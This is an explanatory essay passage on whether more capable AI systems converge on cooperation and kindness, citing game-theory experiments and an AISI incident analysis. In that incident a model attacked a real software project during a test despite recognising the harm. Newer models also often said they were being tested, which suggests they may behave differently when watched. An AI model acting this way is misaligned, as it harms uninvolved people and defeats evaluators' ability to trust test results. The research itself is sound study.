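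In a more hopeful result, a model trained on documents about animals also gave more compassionate answers about people than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. Most of this gain remained after further training. Concern for one group may therefore spread to others, as defenders of the convergence claim would expect, but in this experiment people had to train the initial concern into the model.

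Many of the documents stated that research had shown that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The model became more compassionate after training on these documents. If future models learn from many articles that predict kind machines, some may turn out kind for that reason, and anyone testing the claim on these models could easily mistake the result for proof that intelligence produces kindness.

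### Does reasoning make models cooperate?

If self-interest leads intelligent parties to converge, more intelligent parties should be better at escaping social dilemmas. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with models built to reason at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

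| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four model families, but the differences between companies were just as large. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model almost never cooperated, while Claude almost always did, even after reasoning. If intelligence alone determined how models behaved, Claude with extended thinking should not have been 80 points away from o1. Differences in training seem the most likely explanation.

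A reasoning model may also have had extra training that its ordinary counterpart lacked, so Li and Shirado compared GPT-4o's choices with and without step-by-step reasoning. In their game, four players could each contribute money to a common pot, which was doubled and divided equally among them. If everyone has $100 and contributes it, everyone ends up with $200. But each player gets back only $50 of his own $100, so he always does better by keeping his money. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered straight away and 33% of the time after working through 15 steps of reasoning. In one trial, the steps it wrote included making sure of its self-interest.

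A selfish player has good reason to defect in a single round. A simpler game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept, is a better test of concern for others because the first player gains nothing by giving. GPT-4o gave away 50% on average, while o1, a reasoning model, gave 42%. With reasoning, DeepSeek's share fell from 49% to 28%, Gemini's from 47% to 30%, and Claude's from 41% to 32%. A player who cared equally about both would usually split the money evenly, so reasoning moved every family further from equal concern. However, the money was imaginary and a model has no use for it, so the lower shares may reflect reasoning about how a player in an economics experiment is supposed to behave.

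Reasoning also didn't serve the models' own interests well in repeated games. Over ten rounds in groups of four, players averaged 3,932 points in all-GPT-4o groups and 740 in all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own money while others contributed, but GPT-4o then contributed less and the whole group earned less. Proto and colleagues had found the opposite in people, since their high scorers learned to cooperate when the game was likely to continue. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

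*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar weakness in a repeated game where players could pay to punish those who did not contribute. Reasoning models such as o1 struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models kept contributions high.

Better rules may increase cooperation more than further reasoning does. In *CoopEval* (April 2026), recent models still defected in single-round social dilemmas but cooperated when they could make contracts or let a mediator act for them. This supports the self-interested route, at least for parties that can sign a contract and have someone to enforce it.

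### Knowing that an attack is harmful

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the situation many times to find out why. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often judged it harmful. But when the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often.

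This is close to the case Dung imagined, in which a machine calls an act wrong and does it anyway. The model could already recognise the harm when asked, so it did not need a better understanding of harm. At least in that situation, it lacked a motive strong enough to make it stop.

Newer Claude models attacked less often. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect how they behave when they think someone is watching. Even if the whole improvement is real, the newer models differ from the older one in training as well as ability. To find out which mattered, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in ability or only in the values they learned.
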